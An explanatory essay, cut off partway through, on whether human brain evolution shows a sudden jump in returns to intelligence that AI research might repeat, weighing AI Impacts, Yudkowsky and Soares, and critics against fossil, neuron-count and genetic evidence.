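# Does Human Evolution Show Sudden Returns to Intelligence, and Does That Carry Over to AI Research?

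## The argument and the terms it uses

Humans are great apes, like chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Biologists call all members of this family, including extinct ones, hominids. They use the word hominin only for the human line after it split from the line that led to chimpanzees. That split happened about six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. There are now more than eight billion humans, spread over every continent, and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, all in tropical Africa. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from this contrast that intelligence suddenly becomes much more useful somewhere around the human level, and that AI research may see the same jump.

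The barest form of the argument is in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), under the heading "Hominid variation". AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI may develop, and it was reviewing reasons to expect sudden progress near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities a human has. In steps, the argument goes like this:

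1. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways.
2. In evolutionary time, the distance between humans and those hominids is small.
3. So evolution met a jump in returns, "if not in intelligence itself", somewhere on the approach to human level.
4. So AI research may meet such a jump too.

Evolution here means natural selection. Animals of one species differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and traits that help an animal leave more surviving offspring become more common. Nobody steers this process, and saying that evolution "optimises" for a trait is shorthand for saying that it makes the trait more common.

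Step 1 is safe only because of the words "in certain ways". Ants outnumber people and bacteria outweigh them. What sets humans apart is technology, and the range of places where technology lets them live. Step 2 is a matter of dates, all of them approximate:

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–7 million | The human and chimpanzee lines separate (genetic estimates vary a good deal) |
| 4 million | *Australopithecus*: hominins that walk upright, with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's |
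| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools |
| 2.8 million | Oldest known fossils of the genus *Homo* |
| 300,000 | Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* |
| 12,000 | Farming begins |
| 5,000 | Writing |
| 250 | Industrial production |

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 5% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, farming has existed for about 0.2%, and industry for less than 0.005%. These dates conflict with a careless reading of the argument, in which farming began because brains suddenly grew. People had brains about as large as today's for roughly 96% of their species' history before they began farming about 12,000 years ago, and brain size did not change at that point.

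AI Impacts described the argument without accepting it and gave two reasons for doubt. The first is that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the things humans excel at, a point the AI researcher Paul Christiano has also made. Selection rewarded short-term physical and social success, and by that measure it is far from clear that humans are further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were ahead of less sophisticated animals. If evolution had selected for human-style success, it could at some point have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that did human things somewhat worse, and the gap would look much less sudden. The second reason is that human success may belong to groups more than to individuals. If language let people pool their knowledge, they could together achieve vastly more than apes without each person being vastly cleverer than an ape.

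AI Impacts called the argument weak as things stood, but neither reason refutes it, and AI Impacts did not claim that either did. It listed what would make the argument strong: evidence that individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular measures of cognition that evolution could plausibly have been selecting for, even indirectly; evidence that individual ability explains human success better than the sharing of innovations does; and a quantitative account of how brain size relates to important skills.

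The cases bear on different steps of the argument. Fossil skulls and stone tools are evidence on whether there was a jump or whether step 3 mistakes a long climb for one. Tests that set apes and small children the same problems bear on whether the success in step 1 comes from individual minds. The origin of language and the fate of isolated populations such as Tasmania's bear on the same question, since both concern what people gain from one another. The dispute over what evolution selected for concerns the inference marked by "so" in step 3, because a short interval is surprising only if selection had been pushing towards technology before the interval began. Step 4 needs separate evidence, since one could accept a jump in human evolution and still doubt that AI research will repeat it. That evidence comes from the record of language models and the comparison between human culture and AI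 training.

### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity", a stricter term than "jump", for an advance that puts some measure well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports discontinuities of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred or more as large, so this one is substantial but just short of large. If the measure had stayed at 600 for a century and then risen by 200 units all at once, the size would be zero, because the old trend would also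 have reached 800 by then.

A fast rise can also measure as zero discontinuity, because the earlier trend may be exponential as well as straight. A quantity that has doubled every year for ten years, from 1 to 1,024, will add another 1,024 in the eleventh if the trend continues. That is more than it gained in the previous ten years combined, but it is not a discontinuity, because it follows the trend. AI Impacts applies this to the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the process would not strictly be discontinuous, though AI Impacts grants that it might look much the same to humans. Christiano draws the line in a similar place. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, he expects AI powerful enough for 50% economic growth to come before AI powerful enough for 100%,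 and he thinks the gap between them is likely to be years. A shorter gap would still count as continuous, since the definition does not require progress to be slow.

Measures that start from zero need separate treatment. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one, which on this way of counting is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside because every measure that leaves zero does so once, and there was no trend to break. This matters for the comparison with apes because much of the familiar evidence for human uniqueness has the same form. Other apes have built no cities and made no Moon landings. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) raises this as an objection, arguing that the gap in understanding and technology is, in an important sense, "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated".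 Such a difference is a one-time threshold, meaning a change that brings a large gain only once.

AI Impacts has a useful check for whether a start from zero is significant. If the new thing is important, some broader and older measure should jump too. For humans, that would mean measuring something other apes also have, such as population size or how much land they occupy, instead of Moon landings.

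The measure is hard to apply to evolution, a problem that AI Impacts' short statement of the argument does not address. The method needs at least two earlier data points, and it leaves the choice of trend to the researcher's judgement. Nobody has a dated series for "hominid success", and step 3 does not name one. A ten-year threshold is meaningless when the record consists of scattered skulls and tools whose dates are uncertain by thousands of years. Researchers can still ask whether a particular quantity, such as brain volume or the number of steps in making a tool, left its earlier trend, and by how many hundred thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. By 2018, AI Impacts had verified around five technological discontinuities of more than ten years and knew of several other likely ones. It took this as a sign that discontinuities are rare, which is a reason to want more evidence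 than an analogy before predicting one.

### Returns to what?

Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent or a group achieves for a given gain in cognitive ability. In the argument, the phrase covers several links that could behave differently. A larger or better organised brain thinks better (the cognitive return). An animal that thinks better may leave more surviving offspring (the fitness return). A population that thinks better may develop better tools and, in time, grow much larger. The contrast between humans and chimpanzees is most obvious in technology and population, which belong to the last link. A forecast of a jump in intelligence requires a jump in the first link, between brain and thought.

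A large change in what a group can do does not imply a large change in how well its members learn. Suppose a band of hominins has a stock of skills. In each generation the young lose some skills by copying them badly, and occasionally somebody adds a new one by improving on an old one. If losses exceed additions by 2% of the stock per generation, almost nothing is left after 500 generations, or roughly 12,500 years, which is about how long people have farmed. If the young copy slightly better, so that additions exceed losses by 2%, the stock grows to about 20,000 times its original size over the same period.

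The figures are invented, and no real culture would grow at a fixed rate for so long. But the band's brains did not have to change suddenly. Transmission fidelity, the chance that a skill is copied correctly from one individual to the next, rose by a few percentage points, and a slightly better memory or a longer childhood could have caused that. The result is cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone. The large population that eventually resulted does not show that selection had favoured farming or engineering all along. The fitness return on a slightly better memory may have been small and steady throughout.

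This does not refute the argument. For someone worried about AI's effects on the world, a small improvement that tips a system from shrinking to growing would be alarming however smooth the improvement was. But the separation does change the argument's prediction to a jump in effects, perhaps with no jump in test scores, and only if AI still has a tipping point of that kind ahead of it.

### Who has used it

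Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been the argument's main advocate. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. The collected debate, which includes contributions from colleagues, contains Hanson's "AI Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for an AI's explosive self-improvement) and Yudkowsky's "Surprised by Brains".

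Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with a long report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which includes an inference from fossil hominins to the returns on brain size. His outline of it, in *New report*, also lists a section on how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from humans being individually smarter, and how much from a gain that came only once. Yudkowsky, though an advocate of the argument, had therefore raised the sceptics' question himself five years before AI Impacts wrote its review. Another section of the report covers anthropic bias, the worry that only a species which had made the leap would be around to study it.

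The most widely read version comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's first chapter is called "Humanity's Special Power", and the comparison with chimpanzees is in the book's online supplement, on a page headed *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They compare the change to nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium to a pile can raise the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. The physics stays the same, but a reaction that would have died out now keeps growing. Human and chimpanzee brains, they write, have the same main parts, and the chief difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Hominin brains grew gradually, but a huge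 gap in achievement still opened, and they write that "if it can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs too."

This argument is better than the one about a jump in intelligence because it doesn't require a jump in the brain. But it is vaguer than the fission comparison suggests. Physicists know which quantity has to exceed one for a chain reaction to grow, while Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know what the corresponding quantity was in hominins. They suggest it may have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of many things that all had to be good enough at once. They also concede that language and science, two obvious candidates, may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

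Size alone also looks like a poor candidate. According to the notes to the supplement, AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from the 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) of GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this to show how quickly AI can cover a factor of three or four. But a thousandfold increase is about five successive fourfold increases, so there is nothing special about a single increase as large as the difference between chimpanzee and human brains. AI Impacts had made a related objection to arguments from brain size. If more hardware reliably brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time AI reached any given level, so a jump would require them to suddenly become able to use more.

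Of the critics, Kraus (2025) takes up the comparison most directly, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website *Lawfare*. He asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be a point of no return. He suggests they may be assuming that machine intelligence will advance sharply past some threshold, as human intelligence left chimpanzee intelligence behind once brains had grown several times larger. He replies that such a discontinuity is "far from certain", and that without it researchers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus brings no evidence about apes or hominins, so his reply does not challenge the evolutionary half of the argument. It does weaken the word "probably", because one lineage that crossed a threshold shows that thresholds are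 possible but is little evidence about whether AI will meet one at the point where safety methods have to carry over.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Collier about how much the book's argument depends on the threshold. They hold that it affects only how soon people must act, because AI that keeps improving will overtake humanity at any speed. In her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier argues that humanity gets only one try at controlling superhuman AI, as the book claims, only if that AI differs radically from everything before it. She objects that the printed text mentions fast takeoff in just two sentences of the introduction and does not defend it. In a later comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review, she withdrew some of her wording about explosive self-improvement as inaccurate but maintained that the book's scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity"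 between the first AGI and the systems before it.

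## Brain growth from Australopithecus to Homo sapiens

If returns to intelligence jumped during human evolution, the brain is an obvious place to look for evidence. Brains do not fossilise, but their size can be estimated from the volume inside the skull, which closely matches it. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives average volumes for every hominin species with measurable skulls, along with a chimpanzee average of 405 millilitres for comparison.

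| Group | Approximate date (years ago) | Average (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3–2 million | 461 | 400–560 | 9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| Dmanisi hominins (Georgia) | 1.9 million | 640 | 546–775 | 5 |
| Early African *Homo erectus* (*H. ergaster*) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
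| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 or earlier–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* before farming | before 12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

The brain-size range for each group down to the Neanderthals overlaps the range for the next, so there is no gap between them that would require a sudden enlargement. However, the samples are very small, and specialists disagree about which skulls belong to which species. Measurement also adds some error. Researchers measured one Javan skull at 870 ml using a cast of its interior in water, while others measured it at 959 ml using a CT scan.

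Brain growth also started late. The few measurable skulls from seven to four million years ago held at most 370 ml, less than the chimpanzee average. Nearly all the growth happened in roughly the last two million years, about a third of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

### Steady growth or bursts

Biologists have long disagreed about whether hominin brains grew gradually or in short bursts between long periods without change. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, tested this on skulls from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago. They used the logarithm of brain size because they thought adding 400 ml to a 400 ml brain meant more biologically than adding it to a 1,000 ml brain. They grouped the skulls into 200,000-year intervals and fitted six statistical models: a steady trend, a random walk, no change,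 and three in which a period of no change gave way to something else. The steady trend fitted best by a wide margin and accounted for about 68% of the variation.

The average brain size of a group of related species can rise because existing lineages evolve larger brains, new species appear with larger brains, or small-brained species die out. Du and colleagues estimated that growth within existing lineages accounted for 88% of the increase if hominins are divided into few species, and 64% if they are divided into many. The rest came mostly from the arrival of early *Homo* about two million years ago and the later extinction of small-brained australopiths.

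Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, studied the same question with a larger collection of 285 skulls and took body size into account. They split the age of each fossil into two numbers, the average age of its species and the fossil's own distance from that average. The species average should predict brain size if brains grew mainly because new species replaced old ones, while the distance from that average should predict it if brains grew within species. To account for uncertain dates and disputed classifications and family trees, they built 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible trees and ran each model on all of them.

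Once the models accounted for body mass, only the second number predicted brain size. Within a species, later individuals had larger brains. New species tended to keep the gains because their bodies were larger too. This increase was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. One weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no body-mass estimate, so the team filled in the missing values with random draws from related fossils. The main results did not change when the team filled them in another way, or in any of its other checks.

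Tattersall and colleagues instead think most increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of new species. They argue that their field has grouped too many different fossils into too few species, which would make the replacement of one species by another look like growth within a lineage. The number of species recognised does affect the estimate. When Du and colleagues recognised more species, the share of growth within lineages fell by a quarter, though it remained the larger share.

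Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found a pattern between the two. He combined 233 fossils from fourteen earlier studies and averaged them in steps of 100,000 years. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until near the end of the last ice age. Du and colleagues did not test a pattern with three changes of pace, because none of their six models allowed more than one. The two results therefore conflict less directly than they seem to.

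Whether any of this growth counts as a discontinuity depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. A single line through all of Gingerich's fossils rises by about 52% per million years and predicts roughly 730 ml at 1.6 million years ago. The early African *Homo erectus* average of 825 ml is about 300,000 years ahead of that line. But the line was fitted to data that include the growth it is supposed to test. A trend fitted only to the flat first phase would predict no growth, so almost any later increase would count as an enormous discontinuity.

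Neither calculation implies that the growth was sudden. The early African *Homo erectus* average is 364 ml larger than the *africanus* average. Spread over Gingerich's first growth phase of 500,000 years, or 20,000 generations of 25 years, that difference is less than 0.02 ml per generation. The fossils offer no positive evidence of shorter bursts, but they cannot rule them out, because even a step of 100,000 years covers 4,000 generations.

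### Two late species with small brains

Some hominins kept small brains until recently. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, lived until about 50,000 years ago and stood about a metre tall. Its only measured skull had a brain volume of 426 ml, about 5% more than the chimpanzee average. *Homo naledi*, from caves near Johannesburg, lived about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 465 to 610 ml. Gingerich treats both species as side branches. Püschel and colleagues checked whether the two followed a different pattern from the other hominins, and found that their results held.

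The abilities of these species are less certain than their brain sizes. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review of brain evolution, credits *H. floresiensis* with sophisticated tools and "perhaps" with navigation. The evidence for navigation is that its ancestors reached an island, but a storm could have carried them there on floating vegetation. Early sceptics doubted that a species with so small a brain could have made the tools. The discoverers of *H. naledi* announced in 2023 that it had buried its dead and engraved cave walls. Other archaeologists replied that natural processes could explain the position of the bones and that nobody had dated the engravings.

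AI Impacts suggests that a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain could do human things, only somewhat worse. *H. floresiensis*, a toolmaker with a 426 ml brain, looks much like that creature. But one skull is weak evidence, and a brain that size is relatively larger in a body a metre tall. The ancestry is also unclear. Tattersall and colleagues think the lineage had always had a small brain for its body. Others think it shrank on the island from a larger ancestor, in which case its brain may have kept an organisation that first evolved in a larger one. Either way, the species is a further reason to doubt that brain volume alone was the threshold.

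### How small is the distance?

The argument also assumes that humans and other apes are close together, which can be measured in DNA as well as in time. Geneticists used to compare mainly the stretches of human and chimpanzee DNA that line up neatly, where only a little over 1% of the letters differ. They left out the most repetitive regions, which earlier methods could not read.

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled in most of what was missing by sequencing chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. They read 215 of 290 chromosomes from end to end. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome did not match another species' genome one-to-one. That range covers comparisons across the apes, not just between humans and chimpanzees. It also does not correct the older 1% figure, because it counts other differences,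 such as DNA that one species has duplicated, lost or rearranged.

Yoo and colleagues date the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, somewhat later than the seven million years ago given in *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, an earlier paper from the same project. The new genomes therefore do not make chimpanzees more distant relatives. Neither percentage measures how different human and chimpanzee brains are, because a change of one DNA letter can alter how long brain cells keep dividing in an embryo, while a duplicated stretch thousands of letters long may have no effect.

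The interval is better judged against how much other apes changed in a similar time. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated about 2.5 million years ago, and their brains and ways of life are still much alike. Over the same period, brains in the line leading to humans roughly tripled in size. The interval was short by ape standards, so this step of the argument still holds despite the new genomes.

### Is the human brain a larger ape brain?

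Fast growth in brain volume might hide a qualitative change in the brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel investigated this by counting cells, using a method she developed with her colleague Roberto Lent. It dissolves brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, so researchers can count a small sample and multiply up. Humans turned out to have about 86 billion neurons. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, a review of the genetics, compares this with estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

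The human brain has about 3.1 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, in a volume about 3.3 times as large. This is roughly what enlarging a primate brain should produce, because the number of neurons in primates rises nearly in proportion to brain size. Larger rodent brains pack their neurons less densely, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than brain size. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found the same regularity in other proportions, including the ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer) to neurons elsewhere. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), they concluded that the human brain is "not extraordinary within primates" except in how many neurons it contains. The closeness of the 3.1 and 3.3 ratios is weaker evidence than it appears, because the chimpanzee neuron figure is an estimate and not a full count.

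Even a full count of a brain's neurons would be a poor measure of intelligence unless we also knew where they were. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. All but about six billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Humans have far more neurons in the cortex, with about 18 billion, a fifth of their total, compared with at most about six billion in the elephant.

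One objection to the scaled-up picture is that some parts of the human brain grew more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* repeats an old estimate by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex (almost all of the cortex) in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Anatomists still disagree about where the prefrontal cortex ends. The same paper cites a newer comparison, based on matching landmarks in the two brains, that also found extra expansion in human prefrontal and temporal areas. According to the paper, though, the human neocortex as a whole is the size that the primate rule predicts.

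A different objection concerns body size. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, found that human brains are exceptionally large for human bodies and that the excess grew faster over time. This does not contradict the neuron counts, because a brain can have the normal composition for its size and still be far larger than expected for its body. How much larger depends on the expected relation between brain and body size. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found that this relation is a curve on logarithmic scales, not the straight line researchers had long assumed. Brain size relative to body size is also an unreliable guide to cognitive ability. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but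 *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that gorillas rank higher in cognitive ability.

The visible parts of the human brain mostly look like those of a larger ape. But cell counts don't measure how the cells connect or what they compute, so the important changes could still have been in the brain's "software".

### What growth implies about returns

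In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in having better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information in the same amount of tissue. If quadrupling an australopith's brain were enough to make a human, he reasons, evolution would have produced humans sooner, because selection can change organ size quickly. He then tries to infer from brain growth how those better algorithms affected returns.

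A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. That energy cannot go to muscles or the immune system, so selection should enlarge the brain only until a little more energy there adds as much to fitness as it would elsewhere. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy, and either further thinking were of little use or extra neurons added little thinking, selection would favor a smaller brain. Because hominin brains grew instead, Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that both the cognitive return on brain size and the fitness return on cognition stayed substantial.

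Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. A more efficient engine needs less coal for a given job, but it also makes new jobs worth doing. Efficient bulbs will cut the lighting bill of someone whose rooms are already bright enough, but someone who has been sitting in the dark may install so many that the bill rises.

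A small model shows how much this establishes. Let *n* be the size of the brain, *A* the amount of thinking done by each unit of tissue, and *c* the cost of a unit. The total amount of thinking is then *An*. Suppose that the value of one more unit of thinking falls in proportion to (*An*)^(−*d*), so that a higher *d* means returns diminish faster. Selection enlarges the brain until the last unit of tissue just pays for itself:

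*A* × (*An*)^(−*d*) = *c*

With the cost fixed, the best size is proportional to *A*^((1−*d*)/*d*). Better algorithms therefore enlarge the brain if *d* is less than 1 and shrink it if *d* is more than 1. Growth rules out very steeply diminishing returns, as Yudkowsky concludes. But returns diminish in this model whenever *d* is above zero, and the growth barely constrains how fast. A fourfold enlargement is consistent with a *d* of 0.5 if algorithms became four times as good, and with a *d* of 0.8 if they became 256 times as good.

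The Jevons inference assumes that better algorithms caused the brain to grow. In the model, the brain also grows if its tissue becomes easier to feed, even when its algorithms don't improve. With *d* at 0.5, halving the burden of feeding each unit of tissue is enough to quadruple the brain's size. Hominins probably did find brains easier to feed over time, as they ate more meat and later cooked their food. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues suggest that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still restricts the number of neurons in other apes. To the extent that a better diet explains the growth, the inference loses its basis.

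*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, selection acts on ovarian follicles, the sacs in which eggs mature, and brain size rises because the two traits are genetically linked. The link appears only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what seems to be cumulative culture. Reproducing the fossil sizes does not establish that evolution took this route, but it does show that brains could have grown without direct selection for larger size, a possibility that Yudkowsky's argument from the burdens of a large brain rules out.

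### How quickly a useful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky has a second argument, based on how mutations spread. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers a fraction *s* more surviving offspring than average, in a population of *N*. Even a useful mutation usually disappears, because its first few carriers may happen to die young or childless. The standard approximations are:

- chance of spreading to the whole population: 2*s*
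- time taken if it does: 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations

A mutation with a 1% advantage (*s* = 0.01) in a population of 10,000 has a 2% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 1,840 generations, or some 46,000 years at 25 years each. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance is 0.2% and the spread takes ten times as long. About 130 mutations with the 1% advantage could have spread one after another in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Many more could have spread at the same time, but a mutation that is useful only in combination with an earlier one is not favored until the earlier one is common. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains. A few hundred thousand generations are too few to build a complicated new organ, however strong the selection.

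He also uses the formulas to set a lower limit on the returns from each successful mutation. If each improvement to hominin brains had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, the later ones would have spread very slowly or, more often, not at all. Since brains kept evolving, the returns cannot have collapsed.

That limit holds for fitness but not necessarily for thinking. Yudkowsky himself points to sexual selection. If hominins competed for mates by seeming clever, someone only slightly cleverer than a rival could have had many more children, and a tiny gain in ability would have spread quickly. An AI working on protein folding gets no such benefit from being slightly better. The limit also applies only to the mutations that spread. The formulas don't cover how often useful mutations arise, so these could have become rarer while each one that spread still brought a decent advantage.

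### Did selection on brains become stronger?

Yudkowsky compares evolution's progress with the amount of selection behind it to see whether intelligence became harder to improve as it increased. He thinks it did not. Progress in tools, campfires and brain sizes looks to him steady or mildly accelerating. If selection on brains became stronger as hominins came to depend on them more, that could explain the acceleration without rising returns. He accepts this and claims only that returns did not fall much. The faster growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species therefore fits his account but does not prove that returns rose.

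Du and colleagues estimated how fast brains would have grown under constant selection of ordinary strength. Their formula for the proportional change after *t* generations is (1 + *eβ*)^*t*, where *β* is the strength of selection and *e* is how readily the trait responds to it. They set *β* to 0.28, a typical value from studies of living populations, and *e* to 0.00006, an estimate from modern human brains. With these values, brains would have grown by a factor of 1.2 over 300,000 years, or about 11,110 generations of 27 years. Growth within lineages was slower than that in every period but one. To match the average, they would have had to halve *β*, to a level that is hard to distinguish from zero in field studies. They concluded that selection for larger brains came in episodes separated by long stretches of no change or random drift.

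Gingerich's rates fit that picture. He estimates that brain size typically shifted up or down by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the long-run trend was only 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times slower. Elapsed time is then a poor measure of how much selection acted on brain size, which makes it harder to compare evolution with a research programme. Intermittent selection might mean that a little selection produced a large increase in brain size, or equally that larger brains were a net advantage only in certain conditions.

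Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have had time to catch up, yet a single intelligent species dominates the planet. Fossils make this argument less persuasive than it was for living apes alone. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in Asia, Europe and Africa, and until about 40,000 years ago *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large. The disappearance of these near-equal competitors, quite possibly because of *Homo sapiens*, needs a separate explanation.

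### Why brains stopped growing

A narrow birth canal would be a simple explanation for why human brains are not larger, and if it is the reason, we could infer little from their present size about how useful a larger brain would be. Yudkowsky takes this explanation seriously but doubts that heads had reached the limit, since mothers survive the birth of babies with unusually large heads, and Neanderthal brains may have been larger than those of people today. He infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains, as such, in recent evolution. If so, the returns that drove the earlier growth had weakened well before farming.

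Brains may even have shrunk. Tattersall and colleagues give an average brain size for *Homo sapiens* of 1,499 ml before farming and 1,330 ml today, a fall of about 11%. The older sample has only 29 skulls, and some of the difference may reflect smaller bodies. Tattersall and colleagues attribute the fall to symbolic thought, which they link to the invention of language. They argue that symbolic thought achieved more with less brain tissue, so the surplus tissue became a waste of energy.

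This is the opposite of the Jevons pattern, because the algorithm improved and selection then favoured a smaller brain. Yudkowsky allows for this in a footnote, saying that recent gains in efficiency may have reduced the total resources the brain needs. He adds that people need not have become less intelligent, but that either the fitness return on thinking or the cognitive return on brain size must have levelled off. Tattersall and colleagues' explanation is speculative, since we cannot tell from skulls how people thought. But if it is right, the Jevons inference holds for early *Homo* but not for the period in which people began to farm, write and build machines.

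Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold growth in brain size "tells us very little quantitatively" about what a larger brain achieves when its algorithms stay the same. He claims only that the evolution from *Australopithecus* to humans did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size. This is evidence against the view that each step up in intelligence must always require many times more hardware than the last, but it does not show that more hardware brings a sudden gain.

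### Brain size among living people

The stronger claim is the argument AI Impacts calls "brain scaling." If brain size is the main difference between humans and other hominids, then a moderate increase in size produced an enormous increase in ability, and developers who give an AI system more hardware should expect the same. Differences among living people are also part of the argument. People with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, and small differences in intelligence seem to matter a great deal for work such as devising new theories in physics.

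In 2013 Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and test scores at about 0.3. Later studies, which scanned many more people, have mostly found a correlation of around 0.2. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that brain size statistically accounts for, which is about 4% at 0.2 and 9% at 0.3. Some of that share may not be an effect of brain size, since good nutrition and freedom from parasites in childhood could improve both brain growth and scores.

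The correlation allows a rough test of the argument. Suppose, generously, that all of it reflects an effect of size, that the effect stays linear down to chimpanzee-sized brains, and that brain volume has a standard deviation of 120 ml among living people. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points by design, so a correlation of 0.2 means three more points for every 120 ml. The 925 ml between the chimpanzee and modern human averages would then be worth about 23 points, or 35 at a correlation of 0.3. Many pairs of healthy adults differ by that much, and both people can talk, read and hold a job.

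A linear extrapolation this long is crude, and IQ tests do not apply to chimpanzees. Still, size could explain the gap only if its effect were far greater between species than among people, and the variation among people is no evidence of that. Yudkowsky similarly notes that the mathematician John von Neumann's head was not noticeably larger than other people's. A brain 25% larger than average is within the normal human range, so that much extra tissue does not produce a superhuman mind by itself.

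Evidence from living people suggests that brain size is weakly related to ability. Fossils cannot confirm or refute this, because brain size, wiring, diet and culture all changed together in hominins, and nobody can vary one while holding the others fixed. AI developers can come closer to varying one factor alone by training the same design with more computing power.

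## Chimpanzees, orangutans and children on the same tests

AI Impacts left open whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular measures of cognition, and skulls and neuron counts cannot settle the question. Psychologists have tried to answer it by giving apes and people the same problems. They usually test small children, because adults have had years of schooling and practice that no ape has had.

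### Sixteen tasks for three species

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same sixteen tasks. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and averaged ten years old. The orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesian Borneo and averaged six. None had seen the tasks before. Each participant did all the tasks with a single human experimenter, over three to five hours spread across several days.

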